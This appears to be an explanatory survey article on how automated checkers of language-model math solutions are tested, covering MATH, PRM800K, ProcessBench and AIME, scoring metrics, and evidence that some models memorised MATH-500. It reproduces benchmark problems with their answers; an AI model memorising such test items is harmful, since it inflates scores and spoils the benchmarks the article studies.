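# Competition mathematics as a test of whether automated checkers catch errors in model reasoning

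## What a test of error detection measures

An automated checker is a program or model that reads a solution to a mathematics problem and judges whether it is correct or where its first error is. Most of these solutions now come from large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Researchers mostly test checkers on competition problems, from high-school contests up to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

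Checkers matter because models write long solutions faster than experts can read them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) notes that human evaluation costs more as reasoning grows longer, and *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes proof checking as a growing bottleneck. A solution can also reach the right final answer through faulty reasoning. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts read solutions with right final answers and found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems in the hardest Olympiad-level set.

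### From problems to a score

To test a checker, researchers choose problems, collect written solutions, and label each solution, or each step, as right or wrong. They then run the checker on the solutions and score its judgements against the labels. Every stage involves choices, and some of them change the checker's score a lot.

The solutions in a test of error detection can contain natural errors, which a model made while trying to solve the problem, or planted errors, which someone deliberately put into a correct solution. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses planted errors because planting gives control over the kind and severity of each mistake. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test built on frontier models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems, uses only natural errors because planted ones may not resemble the mistakes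 models make by themselves. Natural errors are probably the better guide to how a checker will perform in use, but planted ones make it easier to find out which mistakes it misses.

Labels usually come from people with competition experience or advanced training in mathematics, who also make mistakes. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) examined the Open Proof Corpus, a large collection of model-written proofs with human verdicts. The human labellers' estimated accuracy is 90.4%. One open-weight model, GPT-OSS-120B, already agreed with 87.7% of the labels when it took a majority vote over eight judgements. Even a much better checker would therefore have almost no room to score higher.

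Tests also differ in what the checker sees. It always receives the problem and the solution. It may also receive a trusted reference solution to compare against, and a marking scheme that allots points to the parts of the argument. Ospanov and colleagues test checkers with and without these aids. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) withhold both in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, because a mathematician exploring a new question has neither.

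A checker's score depends partly on how its prompt is worded. Mahdavi and colleagues had one model check the same contest proofs under several prompts. With a general-purpose prompt, it accepted 99.9% of the correct proofs, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a stricter prompt, it accepted 87% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct. A published score therefore describes a model together with its prompt and aids, and two papers that use the same model may be testing different checkers.

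### The ladder of problems

Test builders draw on a fairly standard set of sources, which vary in difficulty. The easiest is GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH is harder and uses problems from American high-school competitions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a harder high-school contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. OlympiadBench, which is in English and Chinese, and Omni-MATH both collect Olympiad-level problems, and some of those in Omni-MATH have no answer that a simple rule can check. The hardest sources are the proof contests: the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), with six problems over two days; the Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the United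 States and Canada; and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where national teams compete.

The big divide in this sequence of contests is between the AIME and the proof contests, because the organisers mark them differently. The AIME is a qualifying round that several thousand students sit. Its answers are whole numbers, so the organisers mark every sheet by machine, with no disputes over partial credit. The few hundred students who go on to the USAMO write full proofs, and human graders give each proof up to seven points.

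Many proof problems have no final answer to compare with an answer key. In the first problem of the 2025 USAMO, the contestant is given positive integers $k$ and $d$ and must prove that, for every large enough odd $n$, the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$ all exceed $d$. Other problems do have an answer, but finding it is a small part of the solution. The second problem of the 2024 IMO is to find all positive integers $a$ and $b$ for which the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ stays the same for all large $n$. A contestant can guess the only such pair, $(1,1)$, after trying a few small cases, but the hard part is proving that no other pair works. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) uses these two problems to explain why checking final answers doesn't work for proofs.

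### Checkers and their tasks

The simplest checker is an answer matcher. It extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with the known one, either character by character or with a small algebra program that tests whether two expressions are equal. This answer-level checking takes little compute, but it does not examine the reasoning, and it can reject a correct answer written in a different form. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a known answer $(-\infty,-4)\cup(-4,\infty)$ and a solution that ends with "all real numbers except -4". The two are the same set, but a naive matcher would mark the solution wrong. Luong and colleagues therefore use a language model to do the matching.

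A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution. Its forerunner is the verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, who sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and trained a model to estimate the chance that a solution was correct. The only label was whether the final answer matched. They acknowledged that some solutions reached the right answer by flawed reasoning and were labeled correct in the training data. Many PRMs have a similar weakness. A common way to label a step is to let a model continue from it many times and count how often it reaches the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that this measures whether the step *could* lead to a right answer, which a wrong step sometimes can. The tester also has to choose a threshold score below which a PRM counts a step as wrong.

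A critic model is a general language model prompted to examine a solution and describe any errors. It needs no special training, it can reason at length before giving a verdict, and a human reader can check its report.

In the least strict task, the checker judges only whether the whole solution is right or wrong. It can succeed by luck, rejecting a wrong proof because of a step that was in fact correct. Step-level checking, where the checker judges every step, leaves less room for luck, but it requires a rule for steps that follow a mistake. Suppose a solution has $x=2$ where it should have $x=3$, and the algebra after that is correct given $x=2$. Pandit and colleagues count every step that rests on an earlier mistake as wrong. Zheng and colleagues, who give this example, avoid the question with the first-error task, in which the checker identifies the earliest wrong step or reports that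 there is none.

A checker can also be asked for more than a verdict of correct or incorrect, such as a grade from 0 to 7 like those given in proof contests. In the short guide that Luong and colleagues wrote for their graders, 7 means a complete and rigorous proof, 6 a proof with minor errors, 1 a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 a worthless one, though the graders could give any whole number in between. Researchers who want a simple verdict must choose which grades count as correct, and their choices differ. On the same graded proofs, which Ma and colleagues collected, Naik and colleagues count only a 7 as correct in their main results, while Mahdavi and colleagues also count a 6, and so accept proofs with minor errors.

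### The arithmetic of a score

Two rates describe how well a checker gives right-or-wrong verdicts. The missed-error rate is the share of wrong solutions (or steps) that it accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones that it rejects. The usual statistical terms can mislead here because papers disagree on which class is "positive". Pandit and colleagues treat correct solutions as positive, so a true positive is a correct solution that the checker accepts. Naik and colleagues treat flawed proofs as positive, so a false negative is a flawed proof that the checker accepts.

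Write $a_w$ for a checker's accuracy on the wrong items and $a_c$ for its accuracy on the correct ones. Most of the tests combine the two in one of these ways:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac{a_w+a_c}{2},\qquad \text{balanced F1}=\frac{2\,a_w\,a_c}{a_w+a_c}.$$

Balanced accuracy is the plain average of a checker's accuracy on wrong solutions ($a_w$) and its accuracy on correct ones, and balanced F1 is their harmonic mean. Zheng and colleagues call the latter F1, which can be confusing because the usual F1 score combines precision and recall. When a checker judges only whether a whole solution is correct, $a_w$ is 100% minus the missed-error rate. The first-error task is stricter, because a checker that rejects a wrong solution but points to the wrong step gets no credit.

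A checker that is right on 40% of wrong solutions and 95% of correct ones has a balanced accuracy of $(40+95)/2=67.5$ and a balanced F1 of $2\times 40\times 95/135$, or about 56. A checker that accepts everything is right on none of the wrong solutions and all of the correct ones, so it scores 50 and 0. If $a_w$ and $a_c$ are a checker's accuracies on wrong and correct solutions, the difference between the two measures is $(a_w-a_c)^2/\big(2(a_w+a_c)\big)$. This is zero when the two accuracies are equal and grows as they move apart, so a checker can have a respectable balanced accuracy but a poor balanced F1.

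The table compares these scores with raw agreement, the share of all verdicts that match the labels, for two hypothetical test sets. All figures are percentages or scores out of 100.

| Checker | $a_w$ | $a_c$ | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 | Raw agreement if 10% of solutions are correct | Raw agreement if 90% are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 40 | 95 | 67.5 | 56.3 | 45.5 | 89.5 |
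| Accepts everything | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Rejects everything | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Equally good on both | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 67.5 |

A checker that never reads a solution has the highest raw agreement in both test sets. Real proof sets have been even more lopsided. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded models on the 2025 USAMO, and exactly one of the 168 solutions from the weaker models earned full marks. If only full marks count as correct, a checker that rejected everything would have agreed with the graders on 167 of them, or 99.4%. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues chose balanced accuracy for one collection of human-graded proofs because only about 30% of them had full marks, so rejecting every proof would score roughly 70% on raw agreement.

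Correct solutions can now outnumber wrong ones. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the paper on the MathArena evaluation platform. On solutions like those, a checker that accepts everything would score very high on raw agreement. Balanced accuracy would still show that the checker catches no errors, but it is noisy when errors are scarce. If a test set has only five wrong solutions, each one changes $a_w$ by 20 percentage points and balanced accuracy by 10.

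The ordinary F1 score doesn't solve the problem either. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Balanced Accuracy* that it leaves out true negatives and depends on which class is treated as positive. On a set with 90 correct and 10 wrong solutions, a checker that accepts everything gets an F1 of about 95 if "correct" is the positive class, and 0 if "wrong" is.

They also give a more practical argument for balanced accuracy. People often use a checker to compare two solvers, and an imperfect checker shrinks the difference between them. If a solver's true share of correct solutions is $x$, the checker will accept a share

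$$y = a_c\,x + (1-a_w)(1-x).$$

The difference between two solvers' acceptance rates is therefore the difference between their accuracies multiplied by $a_c+a_w-1$, which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. For the example checker, that factor is 0.35. If one solver gets 20% of problems right and another gets 60%, the checker accepts 67% of the first solver's work and 81% of the second's, so a 40-point gap in accuracy becomes a 14-point gap in acceptance rate.

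Balanced accuracy doesn't show how far to trust a single acceptance, which also depends on what share of the incoming solutions are correct. A checker that is 90% accurate on both correct and wrong solutions has a balanced accuracy of 90%. If it receives 100 solutions and only 10 are correct, it accepts 9 of those and 9 of the 90 wrong ones, so half of the solutions it accepts are wrong.

These formulas also don't show whether a checker followed the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that called a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle", correct if the text contained a row of three hyphens, and incorrect otherwise. It matched 65% of the labels on the Open Proof Corpus test set, more than GPT-4.1 did. The rule works because models often failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separated sections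 with hyphens. Balancing the two classes in the score would not necessarily remove this advantage, since the clues are correlated with the labels. For an extra test on problems with known answers, Mahdavi and colleagues took equal numbers of right-answer and wrong-answer solutions to each problem, so that guessing from the topic or the model's habits would do no better than chance.

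## MATH: the first large set of step labels, and a leaked test set

The first large collection of human labels on individual steps covers solutions to problems from MATH, a set of American high-school competition problems. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced MATH in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. They collected 12,500 problems from contests that include the multiple-choice AMC 10 and AMC 12 and the round that follows them, the AIME, and put 7,500 in a training set and 5,000 in a test set. Each problem has a subject, one of seven from prealgebra to precalculus, and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. The first few problems of the AMC 8, an exam for younger pupils, are often level 1, and AIME problems are level 5.

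Every MATH problem comes with a full written solution that ends in a boxed answer. Solvers must box their answers too, so a program can find and compare the two. The matcher that Hendrycks and colleagues wrote ignores spaces, treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number, and accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order. Anyone can therefore sort thousands of solutions by whether the final answer matches, without paying a mathematician. This makes the set convenient for training and testing checkers, though people still have to label the individual steps.

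In 2021 the best model Hendrycks and colleagues tested got 6.9% of the MATH problems right. They estimated from the trend that a model would need about $10^{35}$ parameters to reach 40%. They also gave each of six university students an hour to solve 20 random problems, and the students' scores ranged from 8 to 18. One of the two who scored 18 had won three IMO gold medals and missed the other two problems because of small arithmetic errors.

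### How people labelled the steps

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used MATH to compare process supervision, which trains a checker on a label for each step, with outcome supervision, which trains it on one label for the whole solution, usually produced by matching the final answer. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues had found little difference in final performance between the two on grade-school problems. Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with harder problems, a stronger model and far more human labels, which they released as PRM800K.

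A version of GPT-4, trained to put each step on its own line, wrote the solutions. Human labellers then marked each step as positive, neutral or negative. Under the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to verify. A positive step is all of that and also makes progress towards the answer. Everything else is negative, even a true statement if it is out of place or rests on a calculation too long to check easily. The labellers knew the correct final answer but had no reference solution, because Lightman and colleagues didn't want to bias them towards one method.

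In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, the labellers judged several possible next steps at each point of a solution and could write their own if all of them were bad. This was slow, and many of the alternatives repeated each other. In the second phase, the labellers received whole solutions and stopped at the first step they labelled negative.

Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping the labels at the first mistake. The first is that it keeps the comparison simple. With both kinds of supervision, the checker learns that every step of a correct solution is right and that a wrong solution contains a mistake. Process supervision adds only the location of the first mistake, whereas labels on later steps would have given it a larger advantage in information. The second reason is the amount of human work. When a program can't check a problem's answer, a person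 has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so marking where it occurs adds little work.

They also chose which solutions people would see. A checker learns little from a solution with an obvious blunder, so they ran their best current PRM on many solutions and picked those it rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each. They retrained it on the new labels and repeated the process for ten rounds in all. As a result, only 13.2% of the second-phase solutions reach a correct final answer, although 74.1% of the labelled steps are correct. In a smaller experiment, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made each label as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

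PRM800K's filtered training set has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. To join the second phase, a labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, a modest threshold. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic rewards, puts the share of wrong labels in PRM800K at about 20%, a figure taken from an earlier paper.

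PRM800K is much better suited to training checkers than to testing them. Zheng and colleagues found only 90 solutions in its test portion that could be used to test error-finding. Every wrong solution from the second phase ends at its first wrong step, so a checker could locate the error by naming the last step.

### Choosing the best of 1,860 solutions

Lightman and colleagues therefore scored their checkers by best-of-$N$ selection rather than on finding errors. A solver writes $N$ solutions to a problem, the checker picks the one it rates highest, and a program marks that solution's final answer. The checker's score is the share of problems for which its pick has the right answer.

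To rank solutions, a PRM has to turn its step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the estimated probabilities that each step is correct:

$$\text{score}=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n.$$

Multiplying the step scores treats the result as the probability that the whole solution is free of mistakes. It also slightly penalises long solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 each give about 0.60, and twenty give about 0.36. Using the lowest step score instead made little difference to the results.

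The main test used 500 MATH problems that the checkers had not seen in training. To guard against leaked problems, Lightman and colleagues added questions from Advanced Placement (AP) science and calculus exams and AMC contests that came out after they had compiled the model's pretraining data. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with each selection method. Majority voting, the baseline, takes the most common final answer without using the reasoning.

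| Test | Solutions per problem | Process-supervised checker | Outcome-supervised checker | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MATH problems | 1,860 | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| New AMC 10 and 12 problems (84) | 100 | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |
| All new exam questions (234) | 100 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 61.3 |

The process-supervised checker did better on every test, and on MATH its lead grew with the number of solutions. But the two checkers were trained on different solutions. The outcome-supervised one was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, about ten times as many in total as PRM800K, which consists mostly of convincing wrong solutions. To isolate the effect of the label type, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller checkers on identical solutions, using the large PRM instead of human labellers. Step labels still worked best. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM came second,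 ahead of labels based on matching the final answer, probably because the PRM could reject some solutions that reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. This is decent evidence for process supervision, though it depends on the large PRM's labels being good.

### Why a best-of-N gain is indirect evidence

A best-of-$N$ score depends on a checker's ability to recognise errors, but it doesn't measure that ability. Zheng and colleagues object that the score depends heavily on the model that writes the solutions. If all or none of the $N$ solutions to a problem have the right answer, every checker gets the same score on it. Only problems with both right and wrong answers can separate good checkers from bad ones, and which problems those are varies with the model writing the solutions.

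The score also gives a checker full credit for picking a solution with the right answer, even if the reasoning is wrong. Zheng and colleagues' experts found a wrong step in 18.8% of the MATH solutions that reached the right answer. The answer matching can also be wrong. In the results that Gupta and Joshi collect, one rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of the correct answers on MATH problems but accepted no wrong ones. A language model in the same role accepted 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the correct ones.

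The checker also never has to declare a solution wrong. If it gave every sound solution a score of 0.99 and every flawed one 0.98, its selection would be perfect. But if it judged solutions one at a time, accepting any that scored above 0.5, it would accept them all, for a missed-error rate of 100%.

Best-of-$N$ is a harsh test in one respect, because the checker fails a problem if it rates even one wrong solution above all the other candidates, and here there were 1,860 candidates. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised checker got slightly worse as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool held more wrong solutions that it could rate too highly. The process-supervised checker did not show this decline.

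The PRM still missed errors that a careful student would find. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag holding one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, Bob has six balls, including two in the colour she passed. Returning either of those two makes the contents match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. The solver counted one way per colour instead of two and got 1/6, and the PRM accepted the step. A best-of-$N$ percentage does not show how often this happens.

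### How 500 problems became the standard test

Lightman and colleagues needed labels on many solutions and worried that their checkers would overfit to the 7,500 training problems, so they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into their training set. They kept the other 500, chosen at random, for evaluation. This smaller test set is now known as MATH-500, and its mix of subjects and difficulty levels is close to that of the full test set.

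The selection was sensible for one experiment, but it had two lasting effects. PRM800K put nine tenths of the original test problems online with labelled solutions, and the remaining 500 became a common benchmark for both solvers and checkers. Two years later, *FreePRM* (2025), which trains a PRM without step labels, still describes best-of-$N$ selection on MATH-500 as standard practice.

Lightman and colleagues knew that the problems might already be in their model's training data, since people discuss MATH problems on several websites. They searched their mathematical training text for matching strings and removed the matches, but a string search can't catch every rephrasing. They saw no clear signs of memorisation in the solutions they read. They also argued that any leak would help all their methods about equally, so it would hardly change the comparison between them.

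### Cutting problems short

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested directly whether models had memorised MATH-500. Their method works as follows:

1. Take a problem and keep only the first part of its text, for example the first 60%.
2. Give this fragment to the model and let it continue, choosing the most probable next word each time.
3. Check whether the continuation reproduces the missing text exactly.
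4. Check separately whether the continuation contains the correct answer to the original problem.

One MATH-500 problem asks how many exponents $n$ above 1 allow $2^{24}$ to be written as the $n$th power of a whole number. Wu and colleagues gave two models only the opening words, "For how many positive integers $n > 1$ is". Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and then gave the right answer, 7. Meta's Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors, and answered that. Many questions could start with those words, so Qwen must have either remembered the number 24 or made a very lucky guess.

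The next table shows the percentage of problems for each result when the model was given 60% of the text. "Text" means the model reproduced the missing words exactly, and "answer" means its continuation contained the right answer. AIME 2025 and the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, a regularly updated collection, are newer than the Qwen2.5 models.

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, answer | AIME 2025, text | LiveMathBench, text | LiveMathBench, answer |
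|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 53.6 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 30.8 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6 | 49.6 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Given only 40% of a problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest exactly for 39.2% of the MATH-500 problems. The Qwen models also completed some problems from AIME 2024.

The text column is the stronger evidence. Llama3.1-8B solved 1.6% of the MATH-500 problems in this set-up when it saw them in full, so its failure to answer fragments doesn't show much. The version of Llama trained to follow instructions solved 43.6% of the full problems and answered 15% when it saw only 60% of the text. Some answers are small whole numbers that a model can guess by chance, and some endings are also easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, the basic Llama model completed 17.8% of the problems, which is a rough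 upper limit on how many endings can be guessed at that length. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 65.8%.

A low rate of exact completion doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the test set, either. Qwen3-14B, the chat version of the model in the table, reproduced the missing text of only 7.4% of the problems but answered 24.8% of the fragments. Later training seems to make a model less likely to reproduce a question, but it may not remove what the model learned about the answer.

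### Training on coin tosses

Wu and colleagues made the test to explain an odd result. In reinforcement learning for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards those with the right answer, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Shao and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math models improved on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. According to Gupta and Joshi, random rewards raised the score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards for correct answers. If random rewards can produce most of the gain, either the training isn't teaching much mathematics or MATH-500 isn't measuring it.

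Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment. Qwen2.5-Math-7B clearly improved when a fair coin decided the rewards, and also when it was rewarded for matching a wrong answer that it often gave. Neither kind of reward helped Llama3.1-8B-Instruct much, and both eventually harmed it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the problems in the official chat format and 72.2% without it. Much of its apparent improvement from training was therefore recovery from the low starting score that the chat format caused, rather than better mathematics.

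Wu and colleagues attribute the rest to how the training algorithm limits its updates. It compares a word's new probability with its old one and holds the ratio within a band, here from 0.8 to 1.2. With random rewards, the average update is zero inside the band, upwards below it and downwards above it. A word that starts at a probability of 0.5 therefore drifts between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word that starts at 0.85, the upper edge would be $0.85\times 1.2=1.02$, which no probability can reach, so the average update can only push it up. Random rewards therefore strengthen outputs to which the model already gave a high probability, and they argue that on MATH-500 these include memorised answers.

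To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, with up to 20 operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems with 5 and 10 operations. Correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards produced small, unstable gains on the 5-operation problems, which faded on the 10-operation problems, and reversed rewards quickly ruined the model. They conclude that these results rule out strong mathematical ability as the explanation for the gains on MATH-500.

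That conclusion goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows. Besides being new, the long sums call for different skills from competition problems, and the rewards differed too, with partial credit for close answers. The bias towards confident choices would also strengthen a well-practised method that the model uses too rarely, whether or not it had memorised the problem. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which trained OLMo-2 models on random rewards, argues roughly that random updates can make useful behaviour more accessible if the starting model is already capable of it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains the effect through changes in how widely the model spreads its choices, and argues that its training problems were not in Qwen2.5-Math's listed training data. This doesn't settle whether the model had seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi compare three rival explanations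 and leave the question open.

### Where the recall happens

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B to find the source of the gains. They compared the original model with a version trained on uninformative or wrong rewards, focusing on questions that only the trained version got right. On MATH-500, training made Qwen better at predicting the correct answers but worse at predicting the text of the questions. Llama became worse at predicting both. Qwen's result is consistent with learning a shortcut from the question to a stored answer.

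Next they copied internal activity from the trained model into the original, layer by layer, to see where the correct answers came from. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy on the suspect MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%. The same change left accuracy on the corresponding LiveMathBench questions at 70%. The original model scored 78% on the suspect MATH-500 questions, so the change removed 12 of the 20 points that training had added. That 78% is strange, because the questions were chosen as ones the original model had got wrong. It suggests that the model's answers vary a good deal between runs.

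Yan and colleagues also built a detector for this kind of recall. It measures the activity in layer 19 and weakens 50 selected neurons if it finds signs of recall. The detector found such signs on 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had got right only after training, and the model then lost 19 of its correct answers. It found none on 30 problems from AIME 2025 or 100 from LiveMathBench.

This is good evidence that Qwen2.5-Math has a recall mechanism that affects its answers on MATH-500 but not on new problems. It is weaker evidence that recall accounts for most of the gains, since 109 of the 128 correct answers stayed correct. The way Yan and colleagues sort questions is also a problem. They treat a question as leaked if the model's answer changes from wrong to right, and they count both MATH-500 and the MinervaMath set as contaminated. But in the tests by Wu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Math-7B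 completed only one of the 272 MinervaMath problems when given 60% of the text. The model may remember those answers without the wording, but a change from wrong to right can't establish that.

### Two ways a leak can flatter a checker

All of these experiments test problem solving. A checker can also benefit from leaked problems, in two different ways.

A checker that remembers the answer to a problem can compare it with a solution's final answer and ignore the steps. The MATH portion of ProcessBench, the set of expert-labelled solutions by Zheng and colleagues, has 500 solutions with wrong final answers, all of which contain an error, and 500 with right final answers, of which 94 contain an error. A checker that judged only by remembered answers would reject the first 500 and accept the rest. It would miss 94 of the 594 flawed solutions (15.8%) and raise no false alarms, giving it a balanced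 accuracy of 92.1%.

A checker that remembered the answers would get the same score as one that worked them out, so the score can't be used to tell memory from ability. The two would score differently on new problems, whose answers the first checker couldn't have memorized. Remembering the answer also helps much less when the task is to find the first error, because knowing that the answer should be 7 doesn't show which line went wrong.

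The other way is training on step labels for the same problems. A PRM trained on PRM800K has been trained on about six labelled solutions to each problem, most of them convincing but wrong. If a test contains a new solution to one of those problems with a similar mistake, the PRM may detect it because of that training, which could raise its score even in the first-error task. Researchers can avoid the problem if they know where the test came from. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), for instance, leaves checkers trained on PRM800K out of its results on PRMBench, a test built from the same data. ProcessBench takes its MATH problems from the original test set, nine tenths of which went into PRM800K, so it probably also overlaps with the training data of these checkers.

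Lightman and colleagues held the MATH-500 problems out of PRM800K, so a PRM trained on those labels has not learned from labelled solutions to them. But many PRMs start from a general model that may have memorized the answers. *FreePRM* starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which correctly answered 31.8% of the MATH-500 problems when Wu and colleagues showed it only 60% of the text. The argument that a leak helps every method equally is reasonable for two checkers built on the same model, as in Lightman and colleagues' experiment, but not for comparing a checker built on Qwen with one built on Llama.

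None of these papers measures how much either kind of leak raises a checker's score. The closest evidence comes from Lightman and colleagues, whose PRM kept its lead over the alternatives on new exam questions, so leaked problems can't fully explain its success in 2023. But that was one checker, tested by best-of-$N$ selection, and the result doesn't carry over to later checkers built on models that can reproduce the test from memory. It would be fairly simple to measure the effect directly by running the same checkers on flawed solutions to MATH-500 problems and to new problems of similar difficulty, then seeing whether scores drop more on the new problems for checkers built on Qwen than for the others.

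### MATH-500 in 2026

Leading developers have largely stopped reporting scores on MATH-500. Agarwal and Jain (2026), in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, found no reported score for any of the four frontier models in their August 2026 survey, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. They say the test is widely regarded as saturated. The best Indian model in the survey, Sarvam-105B, scored 98.6%.

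At that level a model gets 7 of the 500 problems wrong, so best-of-$N$ selection could add at most 1.4 points, half the 2.8-point gap between the outcome-supervised checker and majority voting in 2023. A test of error detection with one solution per problem would contain only those seven wrong answers and any right answers reached by faulty reasoning, so its missed-error rate would probably be very noisy. Researchers can still collect plenty of errors on MATH-500 from weaker models, but these may differ from the errors that a checker of current models has to catch.

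## AIME: whole-number answers and few errors left to find

The problems in MATH-500 have been online for years, but the AIME has new ones every February. The contest has two papers a year, each with 15 problems of increasing difficulty and a three-hour limit. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. According to Vals AI's *AIME*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models, entrants come from the top 5% of students who take the AMC 12, and their median score has historically been between 4 and 6 out of 15.

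Like MATH, AIME provides answers that can label whole solutions as right or wrong without extra annotation, but it has no labels for individual steps. Its labels are more exact than MATH's because an answer such as 204 has only one standard form, so a simple program can mark it. A blind guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

Some solutions marked wrong contain no mathematical error. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model from SK Telecom, counts every response that reaches the length limit as incorrect. Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026), a ready-made version of the test in an open library, also counts an empty response as incorrect. This is reasonable for scoring solvers, but in a test of checkers, a checker that rightly found no false step in an unfinished solution would be marked as having missed an error. Test builders should therefore remove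 these responses first.

A checker can also do well on AIME without following a solution's reasoning. AIME's labels come from the final answers, so a checker that judged only by remembered answers would have a balanced accuracy of 100%, compared with 92.1% on the MATH portion of ProcessBench. A checker that can solve the problem has the same advantage. The checker described in *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), which was trained from Qwen3-8B to explain its verdicts, could solve 68% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 66% for the original model.

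### Testing on contests as they appear

Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, avoid leaked problems by testing models soon after each contest publishes its problems. They copy the problems from the official source, check them for typing errors and run the models within hours or, at most, a few days. Each model writes four solutions to every problem with the settings its developer recommends, and its score is the average over the four. The leaderboard carries a warning for any model released after the contest.

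The marking is more careful than most. A program converts each boxed answer into an algebraic expression and compares it with the key, and a language model separately judges whether the two match. A person reviews the response if the program and the model disagree, if the output is suspiciously short, or if the right answer appears in the reasoning but the program failed to extract it. With 30 problems and four attempts at each, a single misread answer changes a model's AIME score by 0.8 points.

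Balunovic and colleagues then compared model scores on AIME 2025 with scores on AIME 2024, which had been online for a year. One year's problems could have been easier, so they used human contestants' scores to adjust for difficulty. They plotted the 2024 score against the 2025 score at each human rank, which gave a line. A model above this line did better on AIME 2024 than a human of the same standing would have done.

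Most models were 10% to 20% above the line. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, was nearly 60% above it. The gap was much smaller on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), a less prominent contest run by students. Balunovic and colleagues think this is because HMMT problems are less likely to be in training data.

This is strong evidence that AIME 2024 scores were inflated, but it doesn't show how. Balunovic and colleagues also count it as contamination when developers use a test to choose settings or pick between versions of a model, which could raise a score even if the model hadn't memorised any problems. Memorisation probably played a part for the Qwen models at least, since they could complete some AIME 2024 problems from partial text but none from AIME 2025.

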